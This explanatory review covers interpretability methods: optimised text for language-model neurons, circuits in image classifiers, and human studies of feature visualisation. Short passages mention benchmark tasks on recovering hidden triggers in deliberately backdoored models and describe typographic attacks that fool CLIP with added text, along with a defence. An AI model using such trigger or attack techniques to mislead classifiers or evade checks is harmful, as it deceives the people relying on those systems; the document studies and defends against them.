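In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested the shortlist on dictionary features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. Within the shortlist, high-ranked tokens were hardly more likely to raise the activation than low-ranked ones, but the largest increases came disproportionately from the top ranks. The gradient also underestimated the effect of many useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. It is therefore a poor guide to any single swap, but using it over many attempts turns up some very good ones.

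### Mixtures of words

In the first attempts, which did not use swaps, Poerner and colleagues fed the model a weighted average of word embeddings and adjusted the weights by gradient ascent. Each word has a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A mixture may activate a unit even though none of its words would do so alone. To end with real words, the method, called Gumbel-softmax, divides the scores by a number called the temperature, which it gradually lowers. At a temperature of 0.2, the same three scores give the first word a weight of 0.993. The method also adds random noise, so that different words get the highest weight at different steps.

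Poerner and colleagues tested Gumbel-softmax on a small model trained on 566,435 image captions. One part of the model predicted the next word, and the other predicted visual features of the scene. Gumbel-softmax produced five-word texts with higher activations than the best ones in the captions, while simpler kinds of mixture produced lower activations than the captions did. For the output unit that predicts the word "race", the best caption fragment was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The optimised text was "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", with an activation of 13.32. This text is ungrammatical, but it shows that the unit responds to motorcycles as well as horses.

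Optimisation also helped distinguish the words that affected a unit's activation from those that were just common in captions. The captions that most activated units in the visual part were full of words like "a" and "in", as most captions are. The optimised texts for those units rarely contained such words, which suggests that the visual part ignored them.

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, applied the same method to BERT, a much larger model, and had little success. They started each search from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most, yet the search often ended with a lower activation than it started with. Changing one word worked more often than changing a whole sentence, but was still unreliable.

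Bäuerle and Wexler found two likely reasons why these searches fail. In one failed search, they tried every token in the vocabulary at the chosen position and found that "hands" activated the neuron most. The search had already given "hands" a very low weight, because a word that works well alone may contribute little to a mixture. As the temperature fell, the search could no longer return to "hands" and was left with three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron strongly. In another case the best word was "for", but words with similar embeddings had little effect on the neuron, so the search could not reach "for" through gradual improvements.

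*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) identified only these two earlier attempts to use activation maximisation on language. Its own method no longer required the optimised input to correspond to real words.

### Trading activation for fluency

GCG works with real tokens throughout, so it avoids the problem of mixtures. But if it maximises activation alone, it usually produces a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and different languages. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a penalty for text that a language model finds hard to predict:

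L(t) = f(t) − λ × H(t)

Here f(t) is the unit's activation for the text t, and H(t) is the text's cross-entropy, the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the language model assigns to each token. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the cross-entropy would be about 3.9, and its exponential, the perplexity, would be 50.

The best value of λ differs from unit to unit, so their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), uses eight values at once:

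1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens.
2. For each text, use the gradient to shortlist 512 tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each text, and replace one token in each copy with one from the shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies. For each value of λ, keep the copy with the highest L.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one of the texts, which helps the search to leave a poor local maximum.

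The result is a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier. It consists of the texts that no other text in the search beats on both activation and fluency. These are four points on the curve for one neuron in layer 27 of Pythia-12B, an open language model:

| Activation | Perplexity | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 2.27 | 29 | wont get it. I think Jace is the best m |
| 3.02 | 62 | wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m |
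| 3.30 | 101 | wont get taken. I think Jace is the surprise m |
| 4.59 | 1,558 | selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m |

For comparison, 12-token passages from the Pile, a large text corpus, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, or a perplexity of about 40. Two standard deviations above that average is a perplexity of about 365, so the first three texts are within the ordinary range and the last is far outside it.

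All four texts seem to predict how somebody will do, and all end in "m". But texts in one population descend from common ancestors, so they may share a word that the high activation doesn't depend on. To check which tokens mattered in some of their texts, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 alternatives for each token and measured how far the activation fell. If even the best alternative lowers it sharply, the exact token matters.

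They studied one neuron in layer 10 more closely, with 60 runs from different random texts. Its strongest activations came from phrases that introduce examples, such as "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". It also responded to the misspelling "exmaple", which would be rare in a corpus, and to odd combinations such as "ie example, if". The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Many unrelated texts gave activations of up to 5, so someone who saw only one of the weaker runs could have missed the theme.

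At a cross-entropy of 4, which is close to ordinary text, the optimised texts activated this neuron by 1 to 1.5 more than the top examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. When Thompson and colleagues targeted random directions in the model's activations, EPO easily beat a search of 100 million tokens if any text was allowed. The search did slightly better when cross-entropy was limited to 6, so EPO's lead on these targets depended on text that people would be unlikely to write.

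Computing time also affects the choice between optimisation and searching a corpus. One optimisation run took about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor and covered one unit, whereas one pass through a corpus can collect examples for thousands of units. Optimisation therefore takes less computing time only when someone is interested in a few units.

### Testing the search methods

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 715 tasks for comparing such methods. In 205 of them, the aim is to find fluent text that activates a chosen dictionary feature of a Gemma or Llama model. The others involve editing stories or finding the hidden triggers of deliberately altered models. In the trigger tasks, EPO never recovered a password longer than one token.

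Replacing one token at a time is difficult when a word consists of two tokens, because changing either alone produces nonsense. Graham and colleagues therefore made two variants of EPO that can change several tokens together. One uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to suggest new versions of the texts every 50 rounds. Every 15 rounds, the other keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with some random ones, and uses another model to fill in the rest.

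The comparison used the best text from each method with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Standard EPO exceeded the top corpus example's activation for 95.1% of features, and the variant that fills in text did so for 96.9%. GPT-4o alone, given the top corpus examples and an automatically written description of the feature, did so for 17.3%. The upper limit is generous, since a cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100. People's fluency ratings agreed closely with cross-entropy on a sample of texts, but repetitive or bland text also gets a low cross-entropy.

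Some of the optimised texts showed that a feature had been misunderstood. One feature's top corpus examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but texts naming famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another responded mostly to the number "1", which its published description did not make clear. Text that GPT-4o wrote from that description activated the feature only weakly.

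How well a method ranks depends heavily on whether fluency counts. In ContextBench, EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of features, because most of GCG's texts fell outside the fluency limits. Cardoso and colleagues scored activation alone on 486 features, and GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of them. Their method, ADAPT, beat both on more than 70%. It first builds several separate texts by adding words to which the model assigns high probability, then improves them with a mix of gradient-guided swaps and more high-probability words.

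Cardoso and colleagues tested whether people understand fluent text better, which might justify some loss of activation. Three raters, one of them an author, scored texts for 60 features from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus examples). Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the scores. Texts from ADAPT scored higher, and GCG's texts with higher activations also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.65. For these features, increasing activation seems to have helped more than increasing fluency. But the raters could see a description of the feature and its top corpus examples, so they were judging whether a text fitted a known answer, which is easier than working out an unknown feature from the text.

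### Writing text from a description

Tigges and colleagues instead started with their AI agents' descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A language model used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This corpus was 20 times the size of the one Thompson and colleagues searched for the "example" neuron, so its strongest activations were harder to exceed.

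This contrasts with GPT-4o's poor result in ContextBench, where it also worked from a description. The agents could test their ideas on the neuron, so their descriptions may have been more accurate. The targets and the models that wrote the text also differed, so the two results do not show which change made the difference.

A description that leads to a very strong activation must be partly right about the neuron, but it may be incomplete. Someone who knew only that the layer 10 neuron in Pythia responds to "for example" could write a sentence with several such phrases that activates it more strongly than any corpus example, yet might not know that it also responds to "ejemplo" or that unrelated texts activate it moderately.

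Tigges and colleagues also ran two tests of how well a neuron's description predicts its activations. In the detection test, a judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. In the simulation test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, in the range where the neuron fires strongly. Switching a neuron off makes the language model's predictions worse, and the simulated activations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

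Random text makes detection easy because it is seldom related to what the neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron responds only to Colorado, but its description is "US states". If half the test passages mention Colorado and the rest are random, perhaps one in a hundred of the random ones will mention another state. A judge who trusts the description will be wrong only about those, and will score 99.5%. If the other half of the passages were about Utah and Wyoming, the same judge would score 50%. The 95% figure therefore shows that the descriptions identify roughly the right subject, but it is weak evidence that they are precise.

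The simulation test is more demanding because the model has to predict how strongly the neuron fires and at which token. The research group EleutherAI considers detection generally easier. It also points out a weakness in the usual simulation score, the correlation between predicted and real activations. If a unit responds to "stop" only in certain contexts, a simulator that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation. Tigges and colleagues instead measured the effect on the language model's predictions, but only for strong activations. They found that descriptions also capture these activations most precisely.

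*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to their study, argues that the choice of text largely determines the value of such results. It suggests testing on harder material, including nonsense, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. It also proposes that any explanation should tell people more about the model's behaviour than they would learn from reading the prompt. testingthewaters did not run these tests.

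### Optimised text, corpus examples and descriptions

For the "example" neuron, top corpus examples would show "for example" in ordinary sentences, but a reader would have to guess whether the phrase or its surroundings mattered. Examples from one corpus can also mislead, as they did for BERT. Optimised text adds "exmaple" and "ie example, if", which help to show that the phrases themselves matter, but it surrounds them with words that may have no effect. A description such as "phrases that introduce an example" is the quickest to read and the easiest to apply to new text, but it omits the evidence behind it. Shone and Dunlap also note that automated descriptions of neurons often fit poorly.

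Of the three, only descriptions have been tested directly in this work for how well they help predict which new passages will activate a unit. Corpus examples have been tested indirectly, because language models often write the descriptions from them. The studies of optimised text measured how strongly it activated a unit, how fluent it was or how well it matched a known pattern, but none gave people the optimised text alone and asked them to predict which new passages would activate the unit. The judge in the detection test was a language model, so the result for descriptions does not show how well a person would do.

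## Use in working out circuits in image classifiers

Researchers have used synthetic images to look for circuits in image classifiers. A circuit is a set of connected units that carries out an identifiable computation, such as recognising a car from its parts. The synthetic images suggest what each unit detects, and the weights show how one unit's activation affects the next unit.

### From an image of a car to its parts

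InceptionV1 has a unit in mixed4c, one of its middle layers, that detects cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues used it as an example of a mechanism that people can read from the weights. The procedure has three steps:

1. Make a synthetic image for the unit and look at its natural examples. These suggest what it detects, in this case cars.
2. Do the same for the units in the previous layer that have strong connections to it. These include detectors for wheels and windows.
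3. Examine the weights between each of those units and the car unit.

The car unit receives the wheel detector's activations from a small grid of neighbouring positions, with a separate weight for each. A wheel raises the car unit's activation if the weight at its position is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The weights for wheels are higher towards the bottom of the grid and those for windows are higher towards the top, which matches the layout of an upright car.

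Suppose the grid had only two positions, top and bottom. Let the weights for windows be 2 at the top and −1 at the bottom, and those for wheels −1 at the top and 2 at the bottom. If each detector has an activation of 1 in its usual place, the car unit receives 2 + 2 = 4. If the car is upside down, the unit receives −1 − 1 = −2 and outputs zero. The weights therefore let a researcher predict how the unit will respond to an unusual arrangement. A synthetic image might also show windows above wheels, but it would not show how far the activation falls when they swap places.

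Reading the weights this way depends on naming the units correctly. If the "wheel" unit responded to any dark circle, for instance, the car unit might respond to a window above a dark plate. The weights provide some check on the names, because it would be a strange coincidence for the weights to put "windows" above "wheels" if the names were wrong.

Researchers can also use weights to distinguish between mechanisms that would fit the same synthetic image. One InceptionV1 unit responds to dogs' heads facing in any direction, and its synthetic image has an anatomically impossible arrangement of parts. Olah and colleagues traced two mirrored pathways through several layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each stage, and later units respond to either. A unit that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout could have produced the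 same image. Some parts of the head also affect the later detectors through more direct connections, so the two pathways are not the whole mechanism.

### Testing the curve detectors

The most thorough test of names like these covers ten units in mixed3b, an earlier layer of InceptionV1. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) set out to show sceptics that the units really detect curves, each at its own orientation. Curves are easy to draw, and the units are close enough to the input for researchers to trace every connection back to the pixels. According to Olah and colleagues, the units respond most strongly to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels.

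Activation maximisation produced curves for these units every time, even with a diversity term, so they probably don't respond as strongly to any other shape. But a unit that responds most strongly to curves could also respond weakly, and far more often, to something else.

To check this, Cammarata and colleagues sampled natural examples across the range of activations for one of the ten units, 3b:379. It was active in only 11% of cases. The strongest activations came from curves like those in its synthetic image, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. They also looked at the unit's values before the network sets negative ones to zero. Values near zero came mostly from images with straight lines or no arcs, and the most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.

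Cammarata then sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The groups separated clearly by activation, so nothing besides curves commonly activated the unit strongly. However, weak activations are much more frequent, and many came from images labelled unrelated.

The importance of these weak activations depends on how it is measured. Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each level of activation by its frequency, so 100 images with an activation of 1 would contribute as much to the total as five with an activation of 20. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the activation of 3b:379.

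They attribute the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the unit by mistake. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could not tell whether some faint curves were really there. To find out, the team multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to 3b:379, which gives its exact contribution, and synthesised an image for the resulting combination of units. This revealed subtle curves in many of the "unrelated" images. It also helped explain why many of the strongest natural examples were clocks, by indicating that the clocks' curves had activated the unit. This may not convince someone who distrusts synthetic images, since the correction relies on them too.

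Drawings provide more independent evidence because they are not generated using the network. The team drew curves with different orientations and degrees of curvature, and the best of them activated the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. The synthetic images had contrasting colours on either side of the curve and small lines perpendicular to it, but the drawings showed that the units can respond strongly without either. They also showed that brightness and colour make little difference and that the units respond to curves with a wide range of radii. However, some barely visible changes in a drawing changed the activation by several standard deviations, a weakness that the synthetic images had not revealed.

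The team used angles made of two straight lines to test whether the units respond to any shape with the right orientation. An angle activated a unit when either line matched part of the unit's preferred curve, and did so most strongly when the whole angle approximated that curve. Each step in rounding the corner raised the maximum activation. The units therefore respond partially to lines and corners, but more strongly to curves.

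A synthetic image also doesn't show how quickly a unit's response falls as a curve is rotated. The team rotated natural examples and plotted every unit's activation against the angle to produce tuning curves. As one unit's activation fell, the next one's rose, which showed that the units detect rotated versions of the same feature. Other units, which respond to curves in two orientations, partly filled the gaps at some angles. Researchers who later trained a sparse autoencoder on the network found additional curve detectors that do not correspond to single neurons.

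The weights show how the network produces these responses. Each curve detector receives input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, over a five-by-five grid of positions. For a simpler detector with the same orientation, the strong positive weights themselves form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. Detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the curve detector. When Olah and colleagues compared curve detectors at different orientations, the pattern of weights rotated with the orientation. They saw no sign of a second strong cause of activation, which a search for the best image could have missed, but they did not understand the role of many of the smaller weights. The published weights for many units in *Zoom In*, including the curve detectors, also combine two successive steps and ignore the point between them where the network sets negative values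 to zero.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a replacement for the network's curve detectors by hand. Rohin Shah reports in the Alignment Newsletter that it has around 50,000 parameters, which one of the team set without looking at those of the original. Specifying them takes far fewer ideas, because most of the units are rotated copies of one another. The artificial detectors responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the proposed mechanism is enough to detect curves, which neither an image nor a plausible reading of the weights could establish. But Shah notes that, unlike the original, the replacement could not cope with varied colours and textures, so it lacks part of the mechanism.

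Olah and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence does not exclude the possibility that the curve detectors occasionally respond to something other than curves. They had expected to study these neurons for a week and spent months, but reported that they had understood the basics at first glance. They had formed the right hypothesis from the synthetic images, and most of their later work ruled out alternatives or added detail.

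First impressions of other units are less reliable. Unit 4a:406, in the next layer, seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded to curves at two other angles. The natural images that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, and *Curve Detectors* concludes that it is better described as a detector of tilted circles.

### Units that respond to pictures and words

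The same methods have been useful for CLIP, a model that links images with text, although its units are more abstract. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied units near the end of its image-processing part. One responds to photographs of spiders, Spider-Man in costume or in comics, and images of the written word "spider". They called such units multimodal neurons. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh first noticed the Spider-Man unit among natural examples rather than in a synthetic image.

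Goh and colleagues developed faceted feature visualisation to study the different things that activate such a unit. It steers the search towards one type of content, such as faces. They also turned English words into pictures and recorded which ones activated each unit most. With the help of these methods, they judged 76% of a sample of 50 units interpretable. Another 18% were polysemantic but had interpretable facets, and 6% remained unexplained. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure is 64% to 88%. They also had difficulty getting feature visualisation to work on the largest CLIP models.

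The researchers occasionally learned new facts from synthetic images. For example, the image for a unit associated with South Africa contained the word "Imbewu", the name of a South African television drama.

Goh and colleagues labelled over 400 images for a unit associated with East Africa. At the highest activations, it responded mainly to flags, country names and other national associations. At medium activations, which are much more common, it responded mostly to people's ethnicity. Someone who looked only at maximally activating images could therefore mistake the unit for a harmless detector of national symbols and miss a possible source of bias. A unit for Donald Trump was more consistent, since over 90% of images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to him. It responded more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence.

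To see how such units could contribute to a decision, Goh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of them, using an average of only three units per ImageNet class. The correct class was among its top five predictions 56.4% of the time, which is poor by modern standards but remarkable for so few connections. The small number of connections also makes the weights easy to inspect. However, the classifier is an addition to CLIP, so its weights show what information the units make available, not necessarily how CLIP uses it.

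OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, the announcement of this research, describes an experiment that comes closer to showing an effect on CLIP's own output. A finance unit responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$". If the unit influences the classification, adding "$$$" to a picture of something else might make CLIP choose "piggy bank", and this worked on a picture of a dog. OpenAI calls this a typographic attack, and found that handwritten labels on real objects could also change the classification.

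CLIP may still be able to tell the objects apart even when these attacks succeed. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah discusses an apple that CLIP classified as an iPod because of a paper label. The task allowed only one label for a picture that contained both an apple and the word "iPod", and better prompts greatly reduced such errors. The attack better supports the narrower conclusion that a unit can affect the answer to a particular prompt.

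A catalogue of units can also be incomplete. OpenAI reports that CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but that researchers found no San Francisco unit. The ability also didn't seem to come from a simple combination of units such as "California" and "city".

### Dumbbells with arms attached

Visualising an output unit can reveal a flaw in a network even when nobody has worked out the circuit behind the unit. In *Inceptionism*, the Google post that led to DeepDream, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) synthesised images for the class "dumbbell". The images contained dumbbells and the muscular arms lifting them. They suggested that the training images may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm.

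The only image prior the post mentions is a simple statistical one, such as requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated, so the arms probably came from the network. The image is therefore good evidence that arms raise the network's score for "dumbbell".

The visualisation is weaker evidence that the classifier depends on the arms. A dumbbell on a rack might still score highly, in which case the arms would be an extra clue and not a serious fault. The post doesn't report scores for dumbbells without arms or arms without dumbbells, which would test this. Nguyen and colleagues did run a test of this kind on their captioning network. They erased the bird from a real photograph and found that the caption still mentioned one.

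### What a unit contributes to later layers

A synthetic image shows that certain content is enough to activate a unit. The unit may still have little effect on the network's answer, because later layers give it small weights or other units supply the same information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information a network represents from information it uses. They cite evidence that a unit's selectivity can be a poor predictor of how much the unit matters for a task.

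Researchers can test a unit's influence by ablation, which means setting its activation to zero or a typical value and measuring how the output changes. If ablating a wheel detector makes the network less likely to recognise cars, the detector evidently contributes to recognising them, and the weights help to explain what it contributes and where.

Each method can mislead if used alone. Suppose two units both detect snouts, and the next layer uses the larger activation. If both activations are 3, removing either unit has no effect, but removing both reduces the result to zero. Someone who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although the weights would show both connections. Conversely, a large weight may come from a unit that is almost never active, and only an experiment on realistic images would show how little the unit matters.

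Networks can also compensate for damage. Hu and colleagues point to language models in which later components partly make up for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies with the input. They compare this to zebra finches, which stop singing normally when researchers temporarily silence a brain region but recover after permanent damage to it. A change after ablation therefore reflects both the loss of the ablated part and the response of the rest of the network.

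Even a clear effect does not identify a unit's role, since a car might become harder to recognise for many reasons. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs, then predicting which quantities should change and which should not. For example, removing the wheel detector should lower the car unit's activation for a complete car, but not for a picture containing only windows. Moving the wheels to the top of the picture should also lower the activation. These predictions come from the synthetic images, and the experiments could prove them wrong.

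### Circuits found by pruning and patching

Reading weights by hand is slow, so many researchers now use algorithms to find the connections that matter. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes a method that starts with a chosen unit and removes connections in a way meant to keep the unit's activation nearly the same across images. The method identifies the connections the unit needs without first interpreting any part of the network.

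The results suggest that recognising a class takes surprisingly few connections. Andrade (2025) extracted a separate circuit for each output unit and adjusted the unit's bias to correct for any overall shift in activation. On new images, the circuits averaged 47.5% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for the whole network. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, a median of 5.0% of connections was enough to reach 85% of the original score on a test of how well the circuit can replace the original.

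In the same study, removing connections at first improved the score, which peaked at 188% of the original with a median of 13.3% of connections left. The proposed explanation is that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways. But a circuit that scores much higher than the full network is not an exact account of how that network works, so a high score does not guarantee the right mechanism.

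Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, look for circuits in vision transformers. They argue that lists of important units show what information a network represents, but not how it travels between components. Their method, Vi-CD, therefore selects connections. It uses pairs of images, such as a photograph of a zebra, x, and a copy, x̃, in which an image-editing model has replaced the zebra with plausible background. Each component v then receives this mixture:

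input to v = Σ_u [i_uv r_u(x) + (1 − i_uv) r_u(x̃)]

Here r_u is the output of an earlier component u, and i_uv is 1 if the connection from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. Suppose three earlier components contribute 4, 3 and 1 for the zebra, and 0, 2 and 1 for the altered copy. The totals are 8 and 3. A circuit that keeps only the first connection gives 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, which preserves most of the difference. Vi-CD checks connections one at a time and removes each one whose removal has little effect on the score for the correct class. Żukowska and colleagues call the resulting circuit faithful if the model's accuracy stays within a small margin when only the circuit carries information about the zebra.

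Their circuits were up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods. They also found circuits for typographic attacks on CLIP. They compared activations for images with and without the added text to identify a direction associated with the attack in each component of the circuit. Suppressing these directions helped defend the model. Changing the proposed mechanism and observing the effect on the output gives stronger evidence about mechanism than a picture of what excites a unit.

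No step in Vi-CD requires a synthetic image, although two of its developers, Schiele and Fischer, also developed VITAL. In this kind of work, visualisation is most useful after the search, when researchers have to explain what the remaining components detect. For a channel in a convolutional network, a few synthetic images and natural examples may be enough for a first guess. But the components in Vi-CD are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which contain many units or pass on many kinds of information. Researchers would have to choose particular neurons or directions inside these components before activation maximisation could help explain what they detect.

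## Predicting a unit's response: synthetic images against real examples

A synthetic image helps people name a unit only if they draw the right conclusion from it. *Feature Visualization* argued in 2017 that varied synthetic images would let viewers predict which real pictures activate a unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how well people make such predictions for units in InceptionV1. They included natural examples only as a simple baseline and were surprised when these helped people more than the synthetic images did.

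### One trial from start to finish

The experiments used a forward prediction task. A person sees an explanation of a unit and then predicts how the unit will respond to something new. In one trial, the unit was a channel in mixed4a, and the explanation consisted of synthetic images made with the 2017 recipe:

1. On one side of the screen, the participant saw nine images optimised to make the unit's activation as low as possible. They contained eyes and shapes like limbs.
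2. On the other side, the participant saw nine images optimised to make the activation as high as possible. They contained eyes and earthy colours.
3. Between these reference images were two real photographs, the query images. One, a picture of a frog, activated the unit strongly. The other activated it very weakly.
4. The participant chose the photograph that seemed likely to activate the unit more, and clicked a number from 1 to 3 to record how confident they were.
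5. The screen then revealed the right answer.

A frog has eyes, limbs and earthy colours, so it resembled both sets of reference images. For this unit, eight of ten participants answered correctly with synthetic reference images and nine with natural ones, although they did not all see the same photographs. Someone who guessed would be right half the time.

Borowski and colleagues chose the photographs by running the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set through the network and ranking them by the channel's average activation, measured before the step that sets negative values to zero. They took the weakly activating query image from the bottom 20 and the strongly activating one from around hundredth place. Natural reference images came from the same two ends of the ranking.

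Borowski and colleagues wanted to know how well people could do under good conditions, so they used extreme query images, gave feedback after every trial and set no time limit.

### Accuracy, speed and confidence

Ten people familiar with this type of network took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units from nine layers. They answered correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with natural examples, so natural examples more than halved the errors. Without reference images, their answers were close to chance. The synthetic images clearly helped, but natural examples, which anyone can find by sorting a dataset, helped more.

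When participants answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with natural examples and reported being very confident much more often. Comparing only correct answers could be misleading if those in one condition came mostly from easy trials. That would probably favour the synthetic images, because participants got fewer of the difficult trials right with them.

A few participants said the synthetic images were exhausting to interpret. Before the experiment, participants rated how intuitive the synthetic images were as explanations of strongly activating photographs. The ratings varied widely between participants and were neutral on average, even though the three units used for the ratings came from a published selection of interpretable units.

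The second experiment tested 23 people on 80 units. Each trial showed one or nine strongly activating reference images, with or without the same number of weakly activating ones. Natural examples led to higher accuracy than synthetic images in all four arrangements. With only one strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% for natural examples and about 64% for synthetic images. Showing nine images instead of one, or adding weakly activating ones, tended to improve accuracy with both types, but more so with natural examples. The weakly activating images may inflate the scores, because they let people eliminate the wrong photograph without understanding what the unit detects.

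Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, later repeated the comparison online with 260 crowdworkers, half of whom saw synthetic images and half natural ones. They used only some of the original units. The gap was 19 percentage points, compared with ten in the first laboratory experiment:

| Experiment | Synthetic images | Natural examples |
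|---|---|---|
| First laboratory experiment, nine strong and nine weak references | 82% | 92% |
| Second laboratory experiment, nine strong and nine weak references | 72% | 91% |
| Second laboratory experiment, one strong reference | about 64% | 73% |
| Online repetition | 65% | 84% |

Accuracy with nine strong and nine weak natural examples was almost the same in both laboratory experiments, but accuracy with synthetic images fell by ten percentage points between the two. The cause is unclear because the experiments used different people and partly different units. The most often quoted figure, 82%, is therefore the best result for synthetic images rather than a typical one.

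The evidence on speed is less consistent. The crowdworkers were about as fast as the laboratory participants with natural examples but faster with synthetic images, so the difference in speed between the two types must have been smaller online. But the crowdworkers were also much less accurate with synthetic images, so some of them may have given up sooner. The 3.7 seconds come from careful participants in a quiet room and may not apply to someone browsing a catalogue of units.

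### Experts, novices and hand-picked units

The experiments by Borowski and colleagues give no clear evidence that people read synthetic images better with practice. In the second experiment, 10 of the 23 people had experience with these networks or with feature visualisation, and the other 13 had none. The two groups did not differ significantly, and both did better with natural examples. The researchers also divided the experts by their familiarity with feature visualisation. With synthetic images, accuracy fell with familiarity in the first experiment and rose with it in the second. Some of these subgroups contained only one person, so both trends are weak evidence.

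Critics had also suspected that published synthetic images look clear because researchers choose the best ones. Of the 45 units in the first experiment, 36 were chosen at random and nine were hand-picked, mostly by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, because they were easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units. The difference was not significant for either type of reference image alone, but it was significant when Borowski and colleagues combined the two. Nine units are too few to rule out a moderate effect. But natural examples were more helpful even for the hand-picked units, so an unlucky choice of units does not explain the main result.

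The more helpful type of image varied by unit. For one unit in mixed4d, only four of ten participants were right with synthetic images, compared with nine with natural examples. For a unit in mixed5b, the numbers were reversed. Borowski and colleagues thought that the reference images in the less helpful condition were too varied to have an obvious theme. With only ten answers per unit and 45 units, some large differences will occur by chance. But these results suggest that a researcher puzzled by one type of image should look at the other.

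### Do real query images favour real references?

The query images and the natural reference images were all photographs, so participants who saw natural references could compare photographs directly. Those who saw synthetic images also had to work out how a strange pattern might look in a photograph. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain how networks behave on natural inputs. They add that synthetic images are supposed to show more precisely what a unit responds to because they are not limited to natural pictures. If so, they should also help people predict responses to photographs.

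This is a good reply for anyone who wants to predict responses to photographs, but it does not show that participants understood the units better with natural examples. Suppose a unit detects dogs' snouts and its natural examples all show dogs on grass. If the query images are a dog on grass and a bus, a participant will choose the dog even if they think the unit detects fur or lawns. The same participant would then wrongly expect the unit to respond to a cow in a field.

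Query images with extreme activations make the matching easier, because a rough idea of the unit is usually enough to tell a photograph near the top of the ranking from one near the bottom. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to query images with less extreme activations. Most photographs activate a unit moderately, and harder trials using such photographs could change both the scores and the gap between synthetic images and real examples.

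The synthetic images also activated their units about ten times as strongly as the natural examples did. Images optimised this far may exaggerate features that have little effect at the activation levels photographs produce. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation once the activation reached the level of the natural examples, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly any recognisable features.

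*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) offers a related explanation. It found that, through most of the network, InceptionV1 processes synthetic images made to excite its last layer along very different paths from natural images. A synthetic image that excites a unit by an unusual route may be a poor guide to what excites the unit in photographs. However, Borowski and colleagues tested units in earlier layers, so this is only a possible cause of their result.

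### Which part of the picture matters?

Supporters of feature visualisation could argue that the task does not test the method's supposed main advantage, which is that synthetic images isolate the causes of a high activation. Zimmermann and colleagues designed a second task to test this claim, reasoning that people who know what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict how changing an image will affect its response.

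The instructions for participants included an example with a photograph of a bird, a dog and some water. The synthetic images for the unit contained bird-like shapes. Participants saw two copies of the photograph, one with a square covering the bird and the other with a square covering the dog, and had to choose the copy that would activate the unit more. The right answer was the copy with the bird still visible.

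In the actual trials, a computer searched a photograph that strongly activated the unit for the position where a square lowered the activation most and the position where it left the activation highest. Each square was 90 pixels wide, or 40% of the width of the image, and had the average colour of the pixels it covered. Both query images are copies of the same photograph, so their overall resemblance to the reference images helps little, and the participant has to know which part of the photograph matters. Someone who had learned only that a unit responds to "dogs on grass" would not know whether hiding the dog or the grass would lower the activation more.

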